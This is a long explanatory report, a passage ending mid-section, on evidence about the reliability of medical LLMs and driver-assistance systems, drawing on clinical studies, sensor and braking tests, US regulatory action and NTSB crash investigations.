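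The researchers prepared 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. They changed some details to protect patients' identities. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how serious the harm could be. Recommending an inappropriate action counted as an error of commission, and leaving out an appropriate one as an error of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the most extreme rating.

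In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an immunotherapy infusion but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described cautiously trying the drug again as reasonable, with other medicines beforehand and a slower infusion. Both models had the details of the reaction, so a more complete history would not have prevented the difference in their advice.

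The main analysis covered 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A missing test, like a tumour that the software left unmarked, is harder for a doctor to notice than a wrong drug written in the plan.

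The percentages are not injury rates, though. An LLM graded the answers, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different LLMs showed almost no agreement when they gave answers absolute scores. Wu and colleagues' grader had the narrower task of matching each answer to the physicians' list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The grading is therefore probably sound, but the standard is stricter than many doctors would apply to a colleague's quick advice.

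Wu and colleagues also made ten altered versions of each case, for example by adding a past illness. Specialists had confirmed that these changes should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases, though the clinical tools declined less. Irrelevant facts can therefore cause errors, as missing information can.

### Patients with their own theories

Advice to patients carries a further risk because patients may present the facts misleadingly. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patient questions were unsafe.

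Hager and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs information from 2,400 real hospital cases and tested whether its order and amount affected their performance. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, the results indicated that a model could diagnose well but do poorly at other parts of the work, such as gathering information and following treatment guidelines.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, changed the patient's beliefs instead. They turned 1,273 questions based on the US medical licensing exam into conversations, with an LLM playing the patient. The patient described the case accurately in one version, while in the other it believed a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever seemed to support it, although the contrary facts were still there. After three rounds, the model being tested chose one of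 four answers.

All six models did worse with the biased patient. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing. Instructions to watch for the patient's bias did not reliably help. But when the researchers gave the transcript to a second model built for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 percentage points for most of the systems. The conversation must often have contained enough information for the right answer, but the first model failed to use it.

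Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the models' errors matched the patient's wrong belief. This is weak evidence that the models were deferring to the patient, because there were only three wrong answers and the researchers had picked the most tempting one. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence. However, the models date from 2024, and the two strongest lost only 7 to 8.5 points, so current models may be less easily misled.

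Tests of MIRA, an LLM-based agent that interviews patients, orders tests and prescribes treatment in a simulated hospital record system, provide some evidence for this. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, changed the simulated patients in six ways. For example, some were convinced that they were healthy, and others that they had cancer. MIRA's accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10 points, and none of the falls was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But they used only 80 patients per condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

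### Better diagnoses than doctors, on written cases

In its main test, MIRA diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors did. Ferber and colleagues used the records of 574 patients from a Boston hospital, each with one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. On 311 of these cases, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians working through the same simulation scored 78.1%, and a second group of six, four of them still in training, scored 71.1%. MIRA was weaker on some conditions, and got 72.4% of all the pneumonia cases right.

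MIRA was also cautious in emergencies. In a separate test, the researchers built 80 cases of pneumonia or lung clots and asked MIRA whether each patient needed a hospital bed. It admitted all 38 patients who needed one, along with 9 of the 42 who did not. A physician who reviewed its prescriptions for 56 patients found no allergy conflicts or serious drug interactions.

In a randomized part of Wu and colleagues' study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better treatment plans with GPT-5.4 available than with conventional resources alone. Even with GPT-5.4, they scored below many of the AI systems working alone, partly because they often left out good suggestions, which in Parasuraman and Riley's terms is disuse rather than misuse.

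These results are strong evidence that current AI has the medical knowledge to diagnose common emergencies. But a written case supplies much that a real consultation does not. MIRA's simulated patients answered from histories in discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they know far more about what was relevant. The simulated patients also gave consistent answers 99.4% of the time when the researchers rephrased a question, whereas real patients forget things and contradict themselves.

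The doctors in the study worked from the same information as MIRA, which makes that part of the comparison fair. But they may have been at a disadvantage because they could not see or touch the patient and had to order each blood test separately through the study's software. The board-certified group requested 28% of the blood tests in the original records, while MIRA requested 51%. Some of the gap in accuracy may come from this difference in testing, which could be smaller in a hospital where doctors order standard panels.

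The researchers also had to choose cases they could score, so they left out patients whose records lacked essential information, such as a chest image for suspected pneumonia. Nobody could have judged the answers fairly without it, but doctors regularly have to make decisions before such information arrives. Wu and colleagues likewise added missing details to some of their cases. In *AI Consilium*, GPT-5.6-Sol did best of the eight systems tested on 300 published cases, all of which had a settled diagnosis.

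Ferber and colleagues also excluded patients whose admission diagnosis was completely different from their final one, so their test provides little evidence of how MIRA would handle patients whom the hospital's own doctors had initially misdiagnosed.

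## Tests of driving systems on their own: rain, fog, darkness, road signs and unusual objects

A driving system, like a medical model at an unfamiliar hospital, can fail in conditions that its training data did not cover. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) examined models trained only on clear daytime scenes to find and label objects in camera images. Their performance on buses fell by more than half in rain and snow and by more than three quarters at night. Performance on pedestrians typically fell by less than 15% in fog and snow, but by more in rain and at night.

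More varied training data would help with this. But bad weather also reduces the information that the sensors collect, and training cannot restore a number that the camera did not capture.

### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of light, so it can read the number on a speed sign or see that a traffic light is red. But Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* that a single picture cannot distinguish a small sign nearby from a large one farther away. In the dark, a camera needs a longer exposure to gather enough light, and this blurs anything that moves. Low sun or oncoming headlights can wash out part of the picture. Fog lowers the contrast between an object and its background, and raindrops on the glass distort the view. Snow can cover signs and lane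 markings so that no camera can read them.

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return to measure the distance to each point they hit. It supplies its own light, so it works at night, and the reflective coating on road signs returns a strong signal. But raindrops, snowflakes and fog scatter the pulses, so fewer return from distant objects and some return from the weather itself. Even in good conditions, few pulses hit a small object far away. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one of Lazar and colleagues' detectors scored 0.68 for locating signs in three dimensions within 50 metres, but 0.20 between 150 and 200 metres.

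Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and how fast it is approaching. The waves are much longer than a fog droplet is wide, so fog hardly affects them. In *UniMPR* (2025), fog and snow degraded methods that used only a camera or only lidar, but a method that added radar still performed well. The task was to recognise a place from earlier recordings, and the researchers simulated the fog, so this is only indirect evidence about detecting a stopped car. Radar gives a coarse picture. It cannot be used to read signs, and it can make an overpass look like a stopped vehicle, the kind of mistake that Ford wanted its cruise control to avoid.

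### How a misread sign becomes a wrong action

Suppose a car is approaching a 20 mph sign at 45 mph on a snowy evening, and snow stuck to the bottom of the "2" makes it look like a "7".

A self-driving car must detect a road sign before it can read it. At 200 metres, about ten seconds away at roughly 70 km/h, a sign may fill only 10 by 10 pixels of the camera image. Darkness and falling snow may delay detection until the car is much closer, leaving it less time to read the sign repeatedly.

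The software then cuts the sign out of the picture and estimates how likely it is to be each kind of sign it knows. It might put the chance of a 70 sign at 60% and the chance of a 20 sign at 35%. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports that networks in its experiments frequently mistook 20 signs for 70 signs. Those experiments included AlexNet, a network from 2012, so they are weak evidence of how often a current car would make this mistake.

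A single reading is often wrong, so some systems combine several. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe a research system that stores its last five readings of each sign. When one label appears often enough with high enough average confidence, the system assigns that label to the sign. It then ignores "unknown" readings and changes the label only if another appears often enough with clearly higher average confidence. Combining readings this way raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

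But it can also preserve a mistake. Say the system needs three matching readings to set or change a label, and the first three are 70. As the car gets close, the headlights show the snow clearly and the next two readings are 20. Two readings are not enough to change the label, so it is still 70 when the car passes the sign.

The planning software, which chooses the car's speed, may receive only the label "speed limit 70", not the unclear image it came from. If the road ahead looks clear, the software may then accelerate, following its rules correctly but using the wrong speed limit.

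A stored map that gives the limit as 20, or a driver who notices the sign, could stop this. But the map may not include a temporary limit at roadworks, and a driver who has grown complacent may not be looking.

A car can also make a mistake after reading a sign correctly, if the sign applies to a different road. Lazar and colleagues tested two rules for judging whether a sign was relevant to the lanes nearby. Even the better rule classed about a third of the irrelevant signs as relevant.

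### Sign recognition in video and bad weather

Many tests of sign recognition use selected still pictures, which can make the software look better than it would on the road. Mishra and colleagues tested three earlier systems on still pictures taken from night-time videos in India, and then on the full videos. The systems' scores on the usual detection measure, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 90 on the pictures to 61 on the videos, from 91 to 70, and from 94 to 66.

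The people who compiled the still pictures had discarded those with severe glare or blur, so the drop partly reflects harder images in the video. The video scores are the better guide because a car has to cope with such images on the road. Mishra and colleagues' own system scored 73 overall but only 57 on rural roads without street lights. These scores are calculated frame by frame, but a car's camera records the same sign in many frames, so a system that misses it in a quarter of them may still read it in time.

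*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested sign-reading software on about 35 minutes of driving past 39 speed signs in work zones. The software recognised 21 signs and missed 18. The researchers blamed the misses on poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog. The software never misread a speed, and it recognised at least one sign in nine of the ten recordings.

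In this small test, the system missed signs much more often than it misread them. The researchers had designed it to favour reliable readings, which probably contributed to both results. But a missed sign can also be dangerous. A car that misses a 25 mph sign and continues at 55 mph needs almost five times the distance to brake to a stop that it would need at 25 mph.

Lazar and colleagues got much better results with a system that combined cameras with lidar and was trained on data from more than 60 countries, collected by the chipmaker Qualcomm. It missed only 0.49% of signs across 221,068 test sequences. The miss rate was 0.52% in clear weather, 0.34% in moderate rain, 0.27% in heavy snow and 0.72% in fog. The researchers attribute the good results in rain and snow to slower driving, which gives the system more time to detect each sign.

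The varied training data probably mattered more than the lidar. On Qualcomm's data, the camera scored 0.62 alone and 0.65 with lidar. A model trained on a public dataset from 14 European countries scored only 0.38. Systems can therefore become better at finding signs in bad weather. But the 0.49% includes only signs that the system missed, not those it misread, and outside researchers cannot check the result because Qualcomm's data is private.

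### Track tests of automatic braking and lane keeping

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Researchers can test it on a closed track by driving at a dummy car or a mannequin without braking.

AAA, the US motorists' association, tested cars in simulated moderate to heavy rain in 2021. Automotive Fleet's *Lane Keeping Assistance Fails 69% of Time When Tested in Simulated Rainfall* reports that the cars hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. With lane keeping on, they left their lane 69% of the time. AAA used a device that reproduced the effect of rain on the windshield, according to Good Morning America. The test therefore mainly covered the camera behind the glass. The cars were from around 2020 and may differ a good deal from those on sale now.

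Cars using partial automation can also fail without bad weather. In a 2020 AAA test, they hit a broken-down car about two-thirds of the time, Fortune (2020) reported.

Darkness has been a particular problem for automatic pedestrian braking. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, gave only four of the first 23 vehicles its top rating in a new night test (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022).

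In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, IIHS researchers Kidd and Spivey (2025) later examined whether brighter clothing and street lighting would help. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its runs, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%.

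The strips help human drivers recognise a person by the way the limbs move. But the Honda and the Mazda did not slow for a mannequin wearing them under any lighting, although both slowed in some runs when it wore plain black. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate pieces instead of a complete human form. They also warn that testing organisations' use of standard-looking mannequins may encourage carmakers to design systems that recognise little else.

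Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent clothing, so AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested that combination on a mannequin. In daylight, a 2024 Honda Accord stopped in time in all five runs. At night, it hit the mannequin at full speed in all five runs, without a warning. When the mannequin wore ordinary clothing at night, the Accord braked in three of five runs and avoided two collisions.

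With so few runs, the difference between the two kinds of clothing could be due to chance. If clothing made no difference and the Accord braked in three of ten runs, all three would be among the five with ordinary clothing about one time in 12. The Honda in the IIHS test also failed to brake for reflective clothing, which makes chance less likely. A Toyota Camry avoided the mannequin in every run, whatever the mannequin wore, so not all cars have this problem.

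AAA also repeated a night test from 2019, with ordinary clothing, low beams and no street lighting. The cars were travelling at about 25 mph:

| Car | Collisions avoided in 2019 | Collisions avoided in 2025 | Remaining runs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | One impact at 11 mph, two at full speed |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | None |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | Impacts at 7, 13 and 22 mph, one at full speed |
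| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | One impact at 9 mph |

The share of collisions avoided rose from 0% to 60% in six years, so results for old models are a poor guide to new ones. But five runs cannot show that a car is reliable, because a car that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all five.

The test driver's behaviour also affects the result. AAA's drivers released the accelerator within half a second of a warning. The Tesla's warning came more than two seconds before the expected impact, but its automatic braking began only about 3 metres from the mannequin. The car had already slowed by then, probably because an electric car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator. Drivers who missed the warning might have hit the mannequin more often.

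Researchers can't convert these failure rates into crash rates without knowing how often pedestrians step in front of cars in each condition and how often the driver brakes first. Kidd and Spivey chose difficult conditions on purpose and stopped testing a condition early if a car kept failing or kept succeeding, so their 59% depends on which conditions they chose and how many runs they made in each. However, the weakness at night does appear on real roads. Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research in which pedestrian braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but brought no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

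### Missed hazards and false braking

The tradeoff between missed hazards and false alarms also arises when engineers combine sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each catch 90% of hazards in clear weather, and heavy rain cuts the camera's share to 50%. Suppose also that each wrongly reacts to 1% of harmless objects, and that their errors are unrelated:

| The car brakes if | Hazards caught in clear weather | Hazards caught in heavy rain | Harmless objects that cause braking |
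|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects a hazard | 99% | 95% | About 2% |
| Both sensors detect a hazard | 81% | 45% | 0.01% |

Requiring both sensors to agree before braking would prevent almost all false braking, but in heavy rain the car would miss more than half of hazards. Braking when either sensor reports a hazard would make the car unusable, because it passes a huge number of harmless objects for every real emergency and would brake falsely too often. Real systems can adjust how much weight they give each sensor as conditions change, but they must first detect that the camera has become less reliable.

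False braking can cause crashes if the vehicle behind does not stop in time. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truckers, describes an investigation that regulators opened in 2023 after 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead. Some trucks had stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other truckers blamed false braking on a guardrail on a curve or the shadow of an overpass. These complaints show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

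### The US automatic-braking standard

Almost all new cars in the US have automatic emergency braking, but they do not yet have to meet a federal standard for how well it works. NHTSA adopted one, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* says a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

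Most carmakers had until September 2029 to comply. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The agency is still inviting public comments, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. It has also postponed new pedestrian-braking and lane-keeping tests in its consumer safety ratings by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

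NHTSA says the technology has progressed less than it expected. In its preliminary tests of 2025 models, cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The Alliance argues that the 62 mph requirement is unrealistic and would make cars brake unpredictably (Reuters, in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). NHTSA has asked for data on false braking, which would help test that claim.

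Safety campaigners call the delay unnecessary. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety says it is puzzling that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The track tests partly support both sides. The results for the Camry and the Subaru show that carmakers can already sell ordinary cars that reliably brake for a pedestrian at night, at least at 25 mph. But at 45 mph a car needs more than three times the distance to stop, so it must recognise the pedestrian from much farther away, often beyond the reach of its low beams.

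## Crash investigations where a driver was supposed to be watching

In a track test, the driver deliberately does not brake, so that researchers can see whether the car will. Crash investigators study cases in which neither the car nor the driver braked. If the car's records are good, investigators can often work out what its sensors detected, where the driver was looking and how much time there was to react.

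In the US, much of this evidence comes from the NTSB, an independent federal agency. It determines the "probable cause" of a crash and recommends changes, but it doesn't assign blame and can't make anyone follow its advice. In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two crashes from early 2024, the one in San Antonio and another in Philadelphia. Both involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system.

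### San Antonio, second by second

The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, had set off about half an hour earlier and was following directions to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and the NTSB concluded that he understood how BlueCruise worked and what its limits were. Police saw no signs of intoxication. The highway was dry, straight and lit, with little traffic.

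The Honda had stopped in the centre lane, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Investigators could not establish why, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment.

The Ford had two automatic functions that might have slowed it, including adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. But the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and above 65 mph its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles that the sensors had never registered as moving. The restriction doesn't apply below 65 mph, so an owner could see the car slow for stopped traffic on other roads and expect the same on a highway. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph limit.

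The other function was automatic emergency braking. The driver had left it on, but it never requested braking. It acts only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest of six confidence levels. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to be confident enough about a stationary vehicle at night and at such speeds. The manual, however, stated that vehicle detection worked up to the car's top speed, although it also warned of weaker performance at night. The Mach-E had done well in official braking tests with a stopped car, but the US tests went no faster than 25 mph and the European ones no faster than about 50 mph.

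Even late braking could have greatly reduced the risk of serious injury. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking hard 146 feet before a stopped vehicle would still hit it, but at about 39 mph. In a study the agency cites, the estimated chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

With neither function responding, only the driver could have prevented the crash. The car's records and a witness's estimate give this sequence:

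| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 | The car warns the driver, with a chime and a dashboard message, after he has looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 5 to 15 | A driver ahead changes lanes to avoid the Honda (her own estimate of the time) |
| About 12 | The Honda comes into the Ford driver's line of sight, 1,300 feet ahead |
| 8 | The car gives a second warning, again after at least 5 seconds of looking away |
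| 5.0 to 3.6 | He looks at the navigation screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | He looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | He looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | He looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | He looks at the road |

The second warning means he had been looking away since at least 13 seconds before impact, so he was not watching when the Honda came into view. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

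In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, according to the NTSB's list of glances. That adds up to 1 second. One NTSB passage also gives a total of about 1 second, but another puts it at no more than 0.4 seconds, which was the length of the longest single glance.

Ford's driver monitoring system restarted its five-second count toward a warning whenever the driver looked at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. In the final five seconds before the crash, this driver looked at the screen 80% of the time, but never for more than 1.6 seconds at once, so the count stayed well short of five. The system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

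A stricter monitor might have helped, but the records don't prove it. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds in total within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. Under those rules, the second warning would have come at least two seconds sooner. It is less clear whether the driver would have received another one. If he had looked away for 5 seconds before the second warning, then from then until the crash his recorded glances away add up to 9 seconds, just short of the 10-second limit, but nobody knows where he was looking between 8 and 5 seconds before impact.

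Those three seconds probably mattered more than the final glances. On the NTSB's assumptions about braking, a car at 74.7 mph needs about 208 feet to stop, a distance it covers at that speed in just under two seconds. Allowing another two seconds to react, the driver had to recognise the danger about four seconds before reaching the Honda to stop in time. His first recorded glance at the road came 3.6 seconds before impact, when he could still have slowed down or steered around the Honda but probably could not have stopped. He could have stopped if he had recognised the danger when the second warning sounded. Ford's system alerted him early enough, but it required only a brief look at the road.

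### Philadelphia: alcohol, a phone and speed

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai in a work zone on Interstate 95. The Hyundai's driver had pulled up behind a broken-down Toyota to help its driver, and both of them died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph where the limit was 45.

This car recorded more about what its sensors detected. Two seconds before impact, they were tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the Hyundai. They then registered nothing in the lane for about a second. They picked up the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level, probably by radar alone. The camera system never identified a threat. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to act.

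The Philadelphia car therefore had a detection problem, and Ford had also programmed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles. In San Antonio, the equivalent computer module failed to record the crash, so investigators could not tell whether that car had detected the Honda.

The Philadelphia driver's behaviour was also harder to interpret. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08, and she also tested positive for THC, the active chemical in cannabis. The monitoring camera recorded her eyes as directed at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact, and the system rated her attentive with high confidence. But an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

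Investigators tested this explanation by putting a man of similar height in another Mach-E and having him look at a phone held in the same place. The system classified him as looking through the windshield. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it could not detect that the phone was between his eyes and the road.

Speed gave both the driver and the car less time to react. The road curved, and the Hyundai would have been visible from about 524 feet away, or for five seconds at 71 mph. At 45 mph it would have been visible for almost eight seconds, although the swerving car may have blocked the view for part of that time. The NTSB also thought the emergency braking would have been more likely to work at 45 mph. The Mach-E had a function that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruising speed, but Ford let drivers use BlueCruise without it. Drivers who turned it on could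 set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph on this road.

The San Antonio crash is the better evidence of overreliance. Its driver was apparently sober, experienced with the car and driving close to the speed limit, which leaves fewer other explanations for his failure to react. In Philadelphia, the NTSB did not interview the driver and could not find out how well she knew BlueCruise. It inferred overreliance partly from the way she had apparently held her phone to avoid warnings. That is plausible, but drunk drivers also use phones and speed in cars without automation, so nobody can say how much BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

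A similar but weaker doubt applies to the San Antonio crash. People also look at navigation screens when they steer for themselves, and the records cannot show whether this driver would have looked at his screen for less time without BlueCruise. To answer that, researchers have to compare drivers with and without automation.

### A paid observer in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had an employee at the wheel to monitor it. According to the NTSB's final report, the car's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and did not assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, which left 0.2 seconds to brake.

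The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at her personal phone on and off throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber, which rarely reviewed the video it had of its operators and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as a contributing factor.

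The cars in the Tempe and San Antonio crashes used different technology, but in both cases the person engineers were counting on to make up for the car's limited braking was looking at a screen. The Uber operator worked for the company and had explicit instructions to watch the road, which suggests that informing customers better would not be enough to solve the problem.

### Earlier Tesla crashes

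The first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, drove into the side of a truck that was crossing the highway. At the time, Tesla judged whether drivers were attentive by the force they applied to the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected force from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time.

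In January 2018 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire truck on a highway in Culver City, California. The truck was stopped in the car's lane, as the vehicle in San Antonio was. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance, and to Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving. Two months later, a driver in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone when his Tesla hit a highway crash barrier. In March 2019 a Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, ran into a truck, as the Tesla in Williston had.

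After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers for a better way to check that drivers were paying attention, since a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where someone is looking. It has since judged five of their responses acceptable. It also asked them to prevent drivers from using partial automation on roads it was not designed for. Ford had no cars with partial automation at the time, but it later adopted both ideas, with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and a hands-free mode that works only on mapped highways. The NTSB credits Ford for this. The 2024 crashes therefore involved a newer kind of safeguard than the Tesla crashes, but drivers could still look at something else most of the time without the system detecting it.

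### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla

The NTSB examines individual crashes, while NHTSA looks for defects across a whole fleet and can order a recall. Several NHTSA investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a partial automation system despite its name.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. FSD relies on cameras alone, so the car needs to detect when their view is too poor and warn the driver to take over. In nine crashes it failed to do this in time, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA reported that in the crashes it reviewed, the system warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

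These crashes involve an additional kind of context gap, because the missing fact is how well the system's own cameras can see. If no warning comes, a driver who relies on one has no reason to think that the cameras are seeing poorly. But glare and fog affect people too. A driver who looks up may see little better than the cameras did, so some of these crashes might have happened even with an attentive driver.

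Tesla changed the warning software after the pedestrian's death, but further analysis showed that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has since raised the case to an engineering analysis, its highest level of investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars. The agency suspects that Tesla underreported such crashes because the company's data did not let it identify them all consistently, as CarComplaints.com also notes in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

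The case was still open on July 2, 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due August 12, with fines of up to $27,874 a day if Tesla missed the deadline. The Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji described the requests in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), based on reporting by the news site Electrek. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and the document could show what its engineers expected to lose. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that change slowed drivers' responses, Tesla would have weakened human supervision as well as the sensors, but NHTSA has not announced any such finding.

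A second investigation concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 as a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, it began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. An attentive driver can see a red light, but may have little time to react if the car slows as if to stop and then drives on.

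NHTSA has also investigated the opposite fault, unexpected braking. It opened a probe into 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed it on July 2, 2026, the same day it sent the questions about poor visibility. It cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closure suggests that some false braking may be tolerable, which has some bearing on Ford's 65 mph rule. But the Teslas had different sensors and software, and a Ford that responded to every apparent obstacle at 75 mph might brake falsely much more often.

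Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla's federal filings listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. This does not show that either system contributed to the crashes, and the public versions of the filings are partly blacked out, which limits what outsiders can learn about the causes.

### Which crashes investigators see

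Fatal crashes can escape notice too. The NTSB heard about the Philadelphia crash because a state police officer asked one of its investigators whether the agency had experience with BlueCruise. Ford learned of the crash only when the NTSB called, a month after it happened. US law doesn't require cars to record whether partial automation was on, and the investigators needed Ford's help to extract and decode the data. Without that help, the NTSB says, neither its staff nor the police could have established that the two cars were in BlueCruise mode.

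The records that exist are often very short. In San Antonio the gaze data covered five seconds, and Ford's continuous record of the trip ended five and a half minutes before the crash. Ford suggested that a loss of power had stopped the main BlueCruise module from saving anything, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing when police arrived. In Philadelphia the module saved only the last two seconds before impact. That was too short to show when the car ahead had swerved, which determined how long an attentive driver would have had to see the Hyundai.

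Successful takeovers leave even less evidence, because nobody investigates them. Two crashes would mean a 20% risk per encounter if BlueCruise drivers had met ten stopped cars on dark highways, but a 0.02% risk if they had met ten thousand, and the NTSB would see the same two crashes either way. Investigations therefore cannot show whether partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents.

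### The driver's duty and the car's design

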